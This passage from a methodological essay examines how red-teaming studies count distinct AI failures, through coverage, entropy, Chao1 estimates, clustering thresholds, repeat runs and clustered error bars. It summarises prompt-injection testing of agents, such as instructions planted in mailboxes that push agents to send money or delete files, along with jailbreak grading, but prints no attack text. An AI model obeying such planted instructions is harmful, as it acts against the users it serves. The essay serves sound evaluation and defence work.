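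QDRT's training rewarded prompts that the style judge recognised as the requested style, so the attackers could have learned to exploit GPT-4.1's mistakes. If so, QDRT should have lost more from relabelling than GFlowNets, whose training had no such reward. GFlowNets lost similar amounts (4%, 11% and 9%), so the test shows no sign of this problem. However, both judges are language models and could make the same mistakes. Wang and colleagues leave tests with human feedback and other lists of styles to future work.

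The list of styles could matter more than the judge, because it has separate entries for role play, hypotheticals and historical scenarios. Bullwinkel's attacker placed every harmful request in a harmless fictional or professional scenario. Bullwinkel and colleagues considered this one strategy, but it could have filled cells in all three columns.

### Choosing what to cover

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) reports near-complete coverage, but its headline coverage leaves out more than half of the tools on the tested agents. ASPIRE looks for prompt injections in agents that handle tasks such as banking, shopping and travel. The reported coverage is 98.4% of tools and 100% of environments, which are the places where an attacker can leave instructions, such as a mailbox or a calendar.

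The 98.4% is 60 of the 61 "access tools", which agents use to read content. ASPIRE reached only 52 of the 90 "action tools" (57.8%), which send money, delete files or otherwise change something. For the shopping agent, it reached 7 of 23. If no tool is on both lists, ASPIRE reached 112 of 151 tools overall, or 74%.

He and colleagues also count unique vulnerabilities, which they define as combinations of consequence, injection method and environment for which at least one attack succeeded. ASPIRE found up to 96 of these. A tool can't raise this count by rewording the same attack, but one cause can still add to it many times. If an agent obeys instructions in any text it reads, the same injection method would count once for the calendar and again for the mailbox, although one fix might stop both.

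The number of vulnerabilities and the coverage of tools can also change in opposite directions. When He and colleagues added a defence called Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text, the number of unique vulnerabilities fell from 96 to 89, while the number of action tools that ASPIRE reached rose from 52 to 58. The defence may have pushed the search towards other tools, or the two searches may have differed by chance.

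### Does entropy reveal a missing category?

Coverage doesn't show whether failures are spread evenly over the categories, so He and colleagues add two measures of evenness. Let p_k be the share of failures in category k, and K the number of valid categories:

normalised Shannon entropy = −Σ p_k ln p_k / ln K

Gini–Simpson index = 1 − Σ p_k²

The first is 1 if all categories are equally common and 0 if all failures are in one category. The second is the probability that two failures drawn at random belong to different categories.

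A small example contradicts the claim by He et al. that normalised entropy "heavily penalizes" missing a rare category. Suppose three categories each contain 33% of failures and a fourth contains 1%. The table compares the effect of missing the rare category with that of missing a common one.

| Categories found | Coverage | Normalised entropy | Gini–Simpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 4/4 | 0.825 | 0.673 |
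| All but the rare one | 3/4 | 0.792 | 0.667 |
| All but a common one | 3/4 | 0.548 | 0.515 |

Missing the rare category lowers the entropy by only 0.03, while missing a common one lowers it by 0.28. He and colleagues point out that −ln p_k grows as a category becomes rarer. But the entropy formula multiplies this term by p_k, which shrinks faster than −ln p_k grows, so the product approaches zero. Entropy is more sensitive to rare categories than the Gini–Simpson index is, but of the three measures, only coverage changes much when a tool misses a rare category.

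Normalised entropy can even rise when a tool misses a category. If an analyst sets K to the number of categories found, missing the rare category raises it from 0.825 to 1. The list of valid categories therefore has to come from a source other than the findings.

It isn't clear which categories the published scores use. With Gemini-3.7-Flash as the attacker, ASPIRE triggered 43 different consequences. The scores for consequences are 0.903 for entropy and 0.736 for the Gini–Simpson index. With 43 categories and a Gini–Simpson index of 0.736, entropy could be at most about 0.67, so the two scores can't both describe those 43 categories. He et al. may have grouped the consequences into a few broad types or averaged the scores over the agents.

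### Neuron coverage

Researchers who test neural networks have tried to avoid handmade lists by using the network's own units as the denominator for coverage. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) proposed neuron coverage, the share of units whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. They argued that code coverage is of little use for neural networks because almost any input runs the same code, even though different inputs activate different units.

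Critics questioned whether activating more units helps find more faults. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) generated test inputs designed to raise neuron coverage. Higher coverage led to fewer detected defects and made the inputs less natural.

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) compared coverage with diversity in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*. They tested image classifiers and used HDBSCAN to group misclassified images into estimated faults. The diversity of a test set was a better guide to the number of faults than the coverage measures.

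That result gives diversity scores only limited support, because the researchers calculated both the diversity score and the clusters from image features extracted by a neural network. Images with more varied features are likely to fall into more clusters, whether or not the clusters correspond to separate causes.

### Estimating what is missing

Coverage can't include failure modes that nobody put on the list. Ecologists counting the species in a forest have a similar problem, because they can't see how many they have missed. Marcel Böhme (2018) applied their methods to fuzzing in *STADS*, treating each test input as a sample and each new behaviour of the program as a species.

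The simplest method is a discovery curve, which plots the number of distinct failures against the number of attempts. The curve flattens as new failures become rare. But a flat curve may only mean that one tool can't find more failures, even though others remain. In Kim and colleagues' Windows benchmark, Grok 4.7's curve was almost flat at 25 findings, while GPT-6 Sol produced 116 on the same components.

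The Good–Turing estimate gives the slope of the curve, which is the probability that the next failure belongs to a new mode:

probability of a new mode ≈ f₁ / n

where n is the number of failures and f₁ is the number of modes seen exactly once. To see why this works, let p_i be the probability that a failure belongs to mode i. After n independent failures, the expected number of modes seen once is Σ n p_i (1 − p_i)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives Σ p_i (1 − p_i)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the probability that a failure belongs to a mode that n − 1 others did not include.

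Chao1 estimates how many modes are missing altogether. It also uses f₂, the number of modes seen exactly twice:

missing modes ≈ f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1))

This bias-corrected version of Chao1 also works when f₂ is zero. Suppose a tool finds 100 failures in 12 modes, with four modes seen once and two seen twice. The chance that the next failure belongs to a new mode is about 4%, and the estimated number of missing modes is 4 × 3 / (2 × 3) = 2, for an estimated total of 14. Ecologists treat Chao1 as a minimum because a sample contains little information about extremely rare species.

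### What grouping errors do to the estimates

Both estimates depend on the smallest groups, which are often the least reliable. Suppose a tool finds 200 failures that belong to 20 modes, with ten failures in each. No mode occurs only once or twice, so Chao1 gives a total of 20. If two failures in each mode have unusual wording, however, the total depends on how the clustering groups them.

| Treatment of the two unusual failures per mode | Groups | f₁ | f₂ | Estimated total |
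|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept with the other eight | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Each in a group of its own | 60 | 40 | 0 | 840 |
| Together in a separate pair | 40 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Removed as noise | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

If every unusual failure forms its own group, there are 40 groups of one, and the Chao1 estimate of the number of missing groups is 40 × 39 / 2 = 780. Clustering has split 20 modes into 60 groups, three times the true number, and adding the 780 gives an estimated total of 840, which is 42 times the true number. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure is new would be 40/200, or 20%, even though no modes are missing.

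Removing the unusual failures gives the right answer here, but it would also remove a real failure mode that is rare. When HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size is three or more, no cluster can have only one or two members, so f₁ and f₂ are always zero and Chao1 always estimates that no modes are missing.

Estimates from real clusterings can differ just as widely. ProbeLLM found 209 failures in DeepSeek-V3.2, and HDBSCAN put 108 of them into 10 clusters and labelled the other 101 as noise. The estimated total is 10 modes if the noise is excluded, but 5,161 if each noise failure counts as a separate mode. Neither figure would be a sensible basis for deciding whether to continue testing.

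A threshold that merges too much has the opposite effect. Suppose the tester found ten more genuine modes besides the 20, each seen once. Correct grouping would give an estimated total of 75. Merging those ten into the larger groups would lower the estimate to 20, and the tester would lose both the rare modes and the evidence that others are missing.

### Attackers that change as they search

Good–Turing and Chao1 assume that each failure is an independent draw and that the probabilities stay the same. Most automated attackers violate both conditions, because they use earlier successes to decide what to try next.

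Mode collapse makes the Good–Turing estimate misleadingly low. Suppose an attacker's first 100 failures include ten modes seen only once, so the estimate is 10%. The attacker then settles on one familiar strategy and finds 900 more failures that all use it. The estimate drops to 10/1,000, or 1%. That may well be right for this attacker, which has almost stopped finding new modes, but the 900 repeats provide no evidence about how many other weaknesses the target has.

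Chao1 would not change in that example, because f₁ and f₂ stay the same. It underestimates the number of missing modes when a tool makes small changes to every successful attack, as many fuzzers do. A mode that the tool found once by chance soon has dozens of members. Once every mode found has at least three members, Chao1 gives zero missing modes, although the tool may have found each one by luck. Chao1 overestimates the number of missing modes when an attacker avoids repeating itself, because many of its modes occur only once even if few are left to find.

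One remedy is to repeat the search several times from scratch and count the runs in which each failure appears. The attempts within a run still depend on each other, but the runs are independent if they don't share results.

### Do repeated runs find the same failures?

In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) ran 24 combinations of language model and agent software twice each on the same production code to find security flaws that were not public at the time. After merging reports with the same root cause, they had 265 confirmed flaws.

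Two runs of the same combination overlapped modestly. The study's Jaccard index, the number of flaws found in both runs divided by the number found in at least one, ranged from 0.35 to 0.83. On average, a single run therefore found 68% to 91% of the flaws that the two runs found together, depending on the combination.

Two runs are enough for a simple estimate of the total number of flaws. Suppose the first run finds n₁ flaws, the second finds n₂, and m of these are found by both. The second run then found m/n₁ of the first run's flaws. Assuming it found the same share of all flaws, the total is n₁n₂/m.

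GLM-5.3, the most successful model, found an average of 121 flaws per run and 160 in its two runs together, so 82 appeared in both. This overlap gives an estimated total of at most 121²/82, or about 179. But the other combinations found at least 105 flaws that GLM-5.3 missed, so the actual total is at least 265. The estimate is too low because a model tends to miss the same flaws each time, which makes its runs look more complete than they are.

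Combining models improves coverage. GLM-5.3 found 60.4% of the 265 flaws, and 38 of the 265 (14.3%) were found by only one model. A language model helped decide which reports had the same cause, so the matching step could have missed that other models also reported some of these 38.

Together, the 48 runs found 776 confirmed defects, including ordinary programming errors. The project's full collection contains 841, so all the runs combined missed at least 65.

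### Repeated findings and correct findings

Snyk, a company that sells a code scanner, tested repeatability on ten small JavaScript projects. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran five configurations of Claude models five times on each project and compared their reports with 44 findings from Snyk's own scanner. The scanner has 100% coverage because coverage is measured against its own findings. The highest coverage by a Claude configuration was 81%. Tal and colleagues say these figures measure agreement with the scanner, not accuracy.

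The models repeated the findings they shared with the scanner much more often than their other findings. Of 158 shared findings, 134 appeared in all five runs. The 161 others were distributed as follows:

| Runs in which the finding appeared | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of findings | 80 | 24 | 23 | 12 | 22 |

Part of this difference may come from the matching rules. A report matched a scanner finding if it named the same type of vulnerability, even at a different place in the code. The other findings counted as the same only if the type, file and line all matched. If a model reported one flaw at line 12 in one run and line 13 in the next, the flaw would count as two findings that each appeared once.

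That would also distort an estimate of what is missing. The version of Chao's formula for repeated runs uses the number of findings seen in exactly one run and the number seen in exactly two, and multiplies the result by 4/5 for five runs. It gives 0.8 × 80 × 79 / (2 × 25), or about 101 further findings. But many of the 80 findings seen in only one run could be the same findings at slightly different lines, and others could be false alarms, so the formula estimates how many more reports the models would write, not how many vulnerabilities remain.

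A finding that appears in every run isn't necessarily correct. In one project, all 25 runs reported that an attacker could insert commands into a database query, but the function only printed the query and never sent it to a database, so there was nothing to attack. In another project, all 25 runs reported the same type of flaw, and the finding was probably correct and the scanner had missed it.

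Runs can agree perfectly and still miss failures. On the largest project, Claude Opus 4.6 High was perfectly stable over its five runs, so an estimate based on findings seen only once or twice would have put the number missing at zero. But all five runs missed every path-traversal flaw on the scanner's list, a type of flaw that lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder.

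## How can a reported count be checked?

Anyone who has the failure cases behind a reported count can check it in six steps:

1. Rerun the failures and discard any that aren't real or don't recur.
2. Report the raw, valid and distinct counts side by side.
3. Vary the similarity threshold and plot the distinct count against it.
4. Repeat the count with a second embedding model.
5. Compare tools only at equal budgets and equal set sizes.
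6. Have people label a sample of pairs as "same" or "different".

Steps 2 to 5 need little human work, but they only show how much the count depends on the method. The labels in step 6 show whether the method merges the right failures.

### Are the failures real?

A failure that appears once may not appear again. Kim and colleagues accepted a Windows report if it produced a crash in at least one of four replays. A single replay would have reproduced the crash for about 89% of the accepted reports. Requiring a crash in all four replays would have cut the unique findings from 248 to 189, but would not have changed the models' ranking by the estimated value of their bugs. An auditor should state how many times each failure was rerun and how often it had to recur.

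Counting successful attacks on chatbots also requires judging whether each response was harmful. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six automatic evaluators with human labels and concludes that the choice of evaluator is itself an important source of variation. In *When Scanners Lie* (2026), a model used to check such judgments agreed with a human annotator on 93.0% of responses.

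Agreement can be much lower on difficult cases. For *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one annotator judged 618 responses without seeing the automatic grader's verdicts. The annotator counted 494 successful attacks and the grader counted 402, but only 342 responses were in both counts, so the grader missed 31% of the attacks the annotator considered successful. This rate doesn't apply to the whole collection, because the grader had given inconsistent verdicts or abstained on 538 of the 618 responses.

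Human labels contain mistakes too. For the *AI Security Leaderboard*, reviewers blindly rechecked the 84 responses on which the evaluator and the first human label disagreed, and changed 18 of the human labels. But rechecking just the disagreements can only make the evaluator look better, because nobody rechecks the responses that the evaluator and the first labeller both got wrong. An auditor should also recheck a random sample of the responses on which the two agreed.

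### Raw, valid and distinct counts

The valid count lets a reader see whether a tool's reports are excluded for poor evidence or for duplication. The table gives all three counts for three of the models that Kim and colleagues tested.

| Model | Raw | Valid | Distinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 138 | 130 | 116 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65 | 62 | 56 |
| Kimi K3 | 32 | 16 | 15 |

Half of Kimi K3's reports failed validation and only one was a duplicate, while GPT-6 Sol had more reports removed as duplicates than for failing validation. Readers could not see this difference from the raw and distinct counts alone.

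The raw count also depends on how many flaws a tool puts in one report. Galea Curmi and Wilde split reports that described several flaws into separate claims before matching them to root causes. They call this matching the hardest part of scaling up their study.

### Other thresholds and other embedding models

A plot of the distinct count against the threshold shows whether the ranking of two tools depends on the threshold. Suppose the plot for tools A and B, which found 5 and 40 weaknesses, contains these values:

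| Threshold | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 900 | 190 |
| 0.95 | 400 | 150 |
| 0.90 | 120 | 90 |
| 0.85 | 30 | 60 |
| 0.80 | 12 | 45 |

The curves cross between 0.90 and 0.85. A report that gave only the counts at 0.95 would rank tool A first, and readers couldn't tell that a looser threshold reverses the order. If the curves never cross, the ranking doesn't depend on the threshold, but it could still be wrong because the embeddings group failures by topic.

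An auditor who checks the count with a second embedding model needs a separate threshold for it. The auditor can choose the threshold at which the second model merges as many pairs as the first, and then check whether they are the same pairs, because two models can produce similar counts from very different groupings.

*IACDM* (2026) gives an example from a related task, in which language models marked duplicates among findings from software projects. The model that wrote the findings marked 71 of 51,565 pairs as duplicates. The strongest outside model marked 340, including 63% of those 71. The two agreed on about 99.4% of all pairs, but only because neither marked the vast majority. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, works out to about 0.2. A compressed version of one model marked 87 pairs, but the full version marked only 17 of those.

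### Equal budgets and equal set sizes

Which tool works better may depend on the token budget. Kim and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol different disassemblers. After a million output tokens per component, it had found an average of 46 bugs with Ghidra and 41 with Binary Ninja. After two million, it had found 70 with Ghidra and 87 with Binary Ninja. An auditor should therefore compare tools at several budgets.

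Comparisons of bug counts also depend on whether the budget is measured in tokens or dollars. With three million output tokens per component, GPT-6 Sol found 116 bugs for $4,318 ($37 per bug), while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 19 for $208 ($11 per bug). DeepSeek might still find fewer bugs than GPT-6 Sol for the same money, because it found only two in its last million tokens per component.

An auditor can average diversity scores over random subsets of equal size, as Lee and colleagues did for Self-BLEU. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published conclusions about attack methods come from comparing figures that are not comparable, and the same caution applies to counts of distinct failures.

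### What do labelled pairs show?

Labelled pairs can be used to measure a method's precision (the share of its merges that are correct) and its recall (the share of repeats it finds). Either can be high while the other is low. *VisCurate* (2026) tests a system that looks for redundant entries in a library of visual skills for AI. The system made no false merges in 13,658 labelled pairs, but it found only 51.2% of the pairs it should have merged. It caught nearly all the exact copies but only 4.6% of the near-duplicates.

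The duplicate check in a *New York Times* search tool is a good model for an audit. *Epstein Files Engine* (Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the newspaper looked for duplicates in a release of about 2.7 million pages. The method used text embeddings and a visual fingerprint to match each page to its most similar other page, and flagged the pair as duplicates if their similarity was 0.92 or more. One annotator then labelled 400 pairs drawn from different ranges of similarity. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's published rates.

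| Similarity | Pairs | Pairs sampled | Share that were duplicates | Estimated duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 or more | 82,417 | 60 | 64% | 53,000 |
| 0.92 to 0.97 | 547,899 | 150 | 22.5% | 123,000 |
| below 0.92 | 2,053,610 | 190 | 1.4% | 29,000 |

The method flagged about 630,000 pairs, of which an estimated 176,000 (28%) were duplicates. It missed about 29,000 of the 205,000 duplicates, or 14%. Nguyen and colleagues accepted many false matches because they wanted to set aside as much old material as possible. A red team that used the same threshold to count distinct failures would merge far too many that are actually different.

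The annotator marked some pairs "unsure", such as those with fully redacted pages, and the rates above exclude them. These pairs make up 18% of the sampled population. The share of flagged pairs that were duplicates could be from 21% to 43%, depending on how one counts the unsure pairs. An audit should report the number of unsure pairs, since leaving them out can make the method look more accurate than it is.

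### Why sample near the threshold and at random?

Pairs near the threshold are the hardest to judge and the ones that a small change in the threshold would affect. In the newspaper's data, about 425,000 of the false matches had similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. A purely random sample of 400 pairs would have contained only about 80 from that range.

Random sampling is even less efficient when the auditor samples from all possible pairs of failures, because repeats are then usually rare. *Efficient Discovery and Effective Evaluation of Visual Perceptual Similarity* (2023) gives an example in which 0.1% of image pairs match. Finding 100 matches would take about 100,000 random pairs, or 17 days of nonstop labelling at 15 seconds per pair.

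But an auditor who samples only near the threshold will miss repeats with very different wording, such as the clock errors about a train and a hospital shift. The sample therefore also needs random pairs from far below the threshold, each weighted by the number of pairs it represents. In the newspaper's audit, the estimate of 29,000 missed duplicates is based on roughly two labelled duplicates below 0.92, which is why the 95% confidence interval for the share of duplicates found runs from 69% to 100%.

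Lam, Imaz Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review*, give a formula for the number of pairs to label in each range:

n = z²p(1 − p)N / (z²p(1 − p) + w²(N − 1))

N is the number of pairs in the range, p is a guess at the share of repeats, w is the desired margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The invented example of 1,000 failures had 473,500 pairs with a similarity below 0.80, and one of the 100 labelled pairs from that range was a repeat. That sample is so small that a threshold of 0.90 could have found anywhere from 14% to 60% of all repeats. The formula gives 1,517 pairs to label for a margin of half a percentage point below 0.80. If 1% of these were repeats, the estimated share found would narrow to between 32% and 47%.

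### Have people checked automatic deduplication?

No published study appears to have had people check how well embeddings merge jailbreak prompts. The nearest equivalent is the human review of merges in the Windows benchmark. The judge in that benchmark compared explanations and crash records, so the review provides little evidence about the accuracy of embeddings.

*PROBE* (2026), a study of bugs found by coding agents, checked its duplicate judgments mainly with a second model. Gemini 3.5 Flash judged whether two reports described the same bug, and Claude Opus 5, which could also read the code, agreed with it on 98.9% of 452 pairs (kappa 0.932). A human reviewed the five disagreements and agreed with Gemini each time. The paper doesn't report a human check of the other 447 pairs, so the two models could have made the same mistakes there. The judge also only compares pairs that pass a similarity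 filter. The researchers set the filter to keep all 217 duplicates that the judge had confirmed in a trial, but this doesn't show how many duplicates it would miss in new data.

*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) merged 6,366 mentions of attacks in research papers into 2,521 groups. One attack appeared under 29 names. Two experts checked 200 of the groups and found that 92.0% were in the right category of a taxonomy, but this doesn't show whether the mentions in each group belonged together.

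The study also shows that people agree less often when the categories are finer. Both experts independently labelled 115 attacks, and they agreed on 70.4% of them with 507 categories and 86.1% with 24. In 29 of the 34 disagreements over the finer categories, one expert had accepted the automatic label and the other wanted a more specific one. An audit of failures will have the same problem unless annotators get a written rule, such as the repair test, and label pairs without seeing the software's output.

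Annotators can agree very closely when the categories are clearly defined. For *LessLeak-Bench* (2025), two annotators independently sorted each pair of possibly duplicated code samples into one of four categories, from "not related" to "exact copies", and a third settled disagreements. The average kappa was 0.94.

Even a trusted set of labels may need checking. *GPTrace* (2025) uses a benchmark in which crashes with the same cause were supposed to share a label. Researchers found that several labels described the same bug, and *GPTrace* reduced the number of labels from 61 to 54. A method that grouped those crashes correctly would have received a lower score under the original labels.

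### How repeats make error margins too small

Repeats make an attack success rate (ASR) look more precise than it is. If 20 prompts are rewordings of one attack, the result for the first says a lot about the results for the other 19, so they provide much less information than 20 unrelated prompts. The design effect measures this loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of prompts in each group, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two prompts in the same group. Dividing the total number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

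Suppose a red team tests 1,000 prompts in 50 groups of 20, outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.5, and half the prompts succeed. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the effective sample size is 1,000/10.5, or about 95. If the prompts were independent, the 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000), or about 3 percentage points. With an effective sample of 95, it is about 10 points, so the success rate should be reported as 50% ± 10 points.

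Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which don't require a separate estimate of ρ or groups of equal size. Let s_ic be the result of prompt i in group c (1 for a success and 0 for a failure), s̄ the average result, n the number of prompts and SE the ordinary standard error. Then

clustered SE = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄))

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different prompts i and j in the same group. The products tend to be positive if prompts in a group succeed or fail together, and they tend to cancel out if the results are unrelated. If every group in the example succeeded or failed as a whole, the standard error would be 7.1 points, the same as for 50 independent prompts.

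On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. That corresponds to a design effect of about 9.3, close to the one in the invented example. Miller advises reporting the number of groups alongside the number of questions. If two tools attack the same requests, the auditor should analyse the difference between their results on each request, which usually gives a smaller margin of error. *evalci* (2026) describes software for clustered and paired comparisons.

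A correction for near-duplicates must account for differences in group size. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, found that a set of 200 questions about hazardous topics contained only 162 distinct ones. They conclude that an interval based on 200 independent questions is too narrow by a factor of √(200/162), or 1.11. That factor is correct if every group has the same weight. But in a simple average over all questions, a group of 12 counts 12 times as much as a question with no near-duplicates. The formula for the design effect then needs Σm²/n in place of m. For this set, Σm²/n is 486/200 = 2.43. If all questions in each group had the same result, the interval would be too narrow by a factor of √2.43, or 1.56.

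Near-duplicate questions can also change the rate. Claude Opus 4.5 gave no harmful answer to 23.0% of the 200 questions, but that share rises to 28.4% when each group of near-duplicates has equal weight. Both figures would result if there were 46 such questions and none had a near-duplicate in the set.

### Resampling whole groups

The bootstrap estimates a margin of error by drawing new samples from the data. For grouped prompts, the auditor draws 50 groups at random from the 50, allowing the same group to come up more than once, and calculates the ASR over all their prompts. The auditor repeats this a few thousand times and takes the range of the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

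*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* uses this method with 2,000 draws, keeping the eight attacks on each harmful request together to account for similarities between them. But if an attacker used one strategy for every request, the results could also be correlated across requests, and the interval would still be too narrow.

Kim and colleagues resampled the Windows components in their comparison of disassemblers. GPT-6 Sol found 22% more bugs with IDA Pro than with Ghidra, but the 95% interval ran from 3% fewer to 93% more, so the difference could easily be due to the choice of components.

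This bootstrap works for rates and averages, but not for the distinct count itself. Drawing 50 groups from 50 with replacement gives only about 32 different groups, so the resampled counts would be too low. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against intervals based on the normal distribution with fewer than a few hundred data points, so the 10-point margin in the example, which has only 50 groups, is approximate.

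### A cheaper audit

Labelling 1,517 pairs would take about six hours if they were images, at 15 seconds a pair. Chatbot transcripts might take two minutes a pair, or about 50 hours in total, and twice that with two annotators. A smaller sample would take less time but make the estimates less accurate. When Lam and colleagues tested their method on personal records, reviewing about 7% of the candidate pairs instead of 23% roughly doubled the overall error. The estimates lost the most accuracy in the middle ranges of similarity, where matches and non-matches are mixed.

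Sorting is much faster than labelling pairs. If an expert sorts 50 randomly chosen failures into piles by cause, the piles show which of the 1,225 pairs have the same cause and which have different causes. The auditor can then compare the number of piles with the number of groups the software finds in the same 50 failures. For a tool like A, with five weaknesses, the expert would probably make five piles, and a much higher automatic count would be obvious. The method works less well when a tool has found hundreds of failure modes, because 50 failures would then contain few repeats.

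When the main concern is an inflated count, the auditor can compare each group with its most similar neighbour. For a report of 40 distinct failures, this takes at most 40 comparisons, instead of the 780 needed to compare every pair. If people judge many of these pairs to be repeats, the count is too high, but finding none doesn't rule out repeats with very different wording.

Auditors can also plant repeats, as *VisCurate* does with duplicates. They might reword 50 known failures, check that the new versions still cause failures, add them to the collection and see how many the software merges with the originals. This requires no pair labels, but the result applies only to the kinds of rewording the auditors thought of.

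A language model could label many more pairs at low cost, but the low agreement in *IACDM* is a reason to test the model before relying on it. A reasonable compromise is to have people label a few hundred pairs, use a model for the rest, and have people check a random sample of the model's labels, including pairs on which the model and the embeddings agree. If a paper claims that one tool finds more distinct failures than another, spending an afternoon sorting 50 failures from each tool would provide better evidence than reporting a diversity score to a second decimal place.
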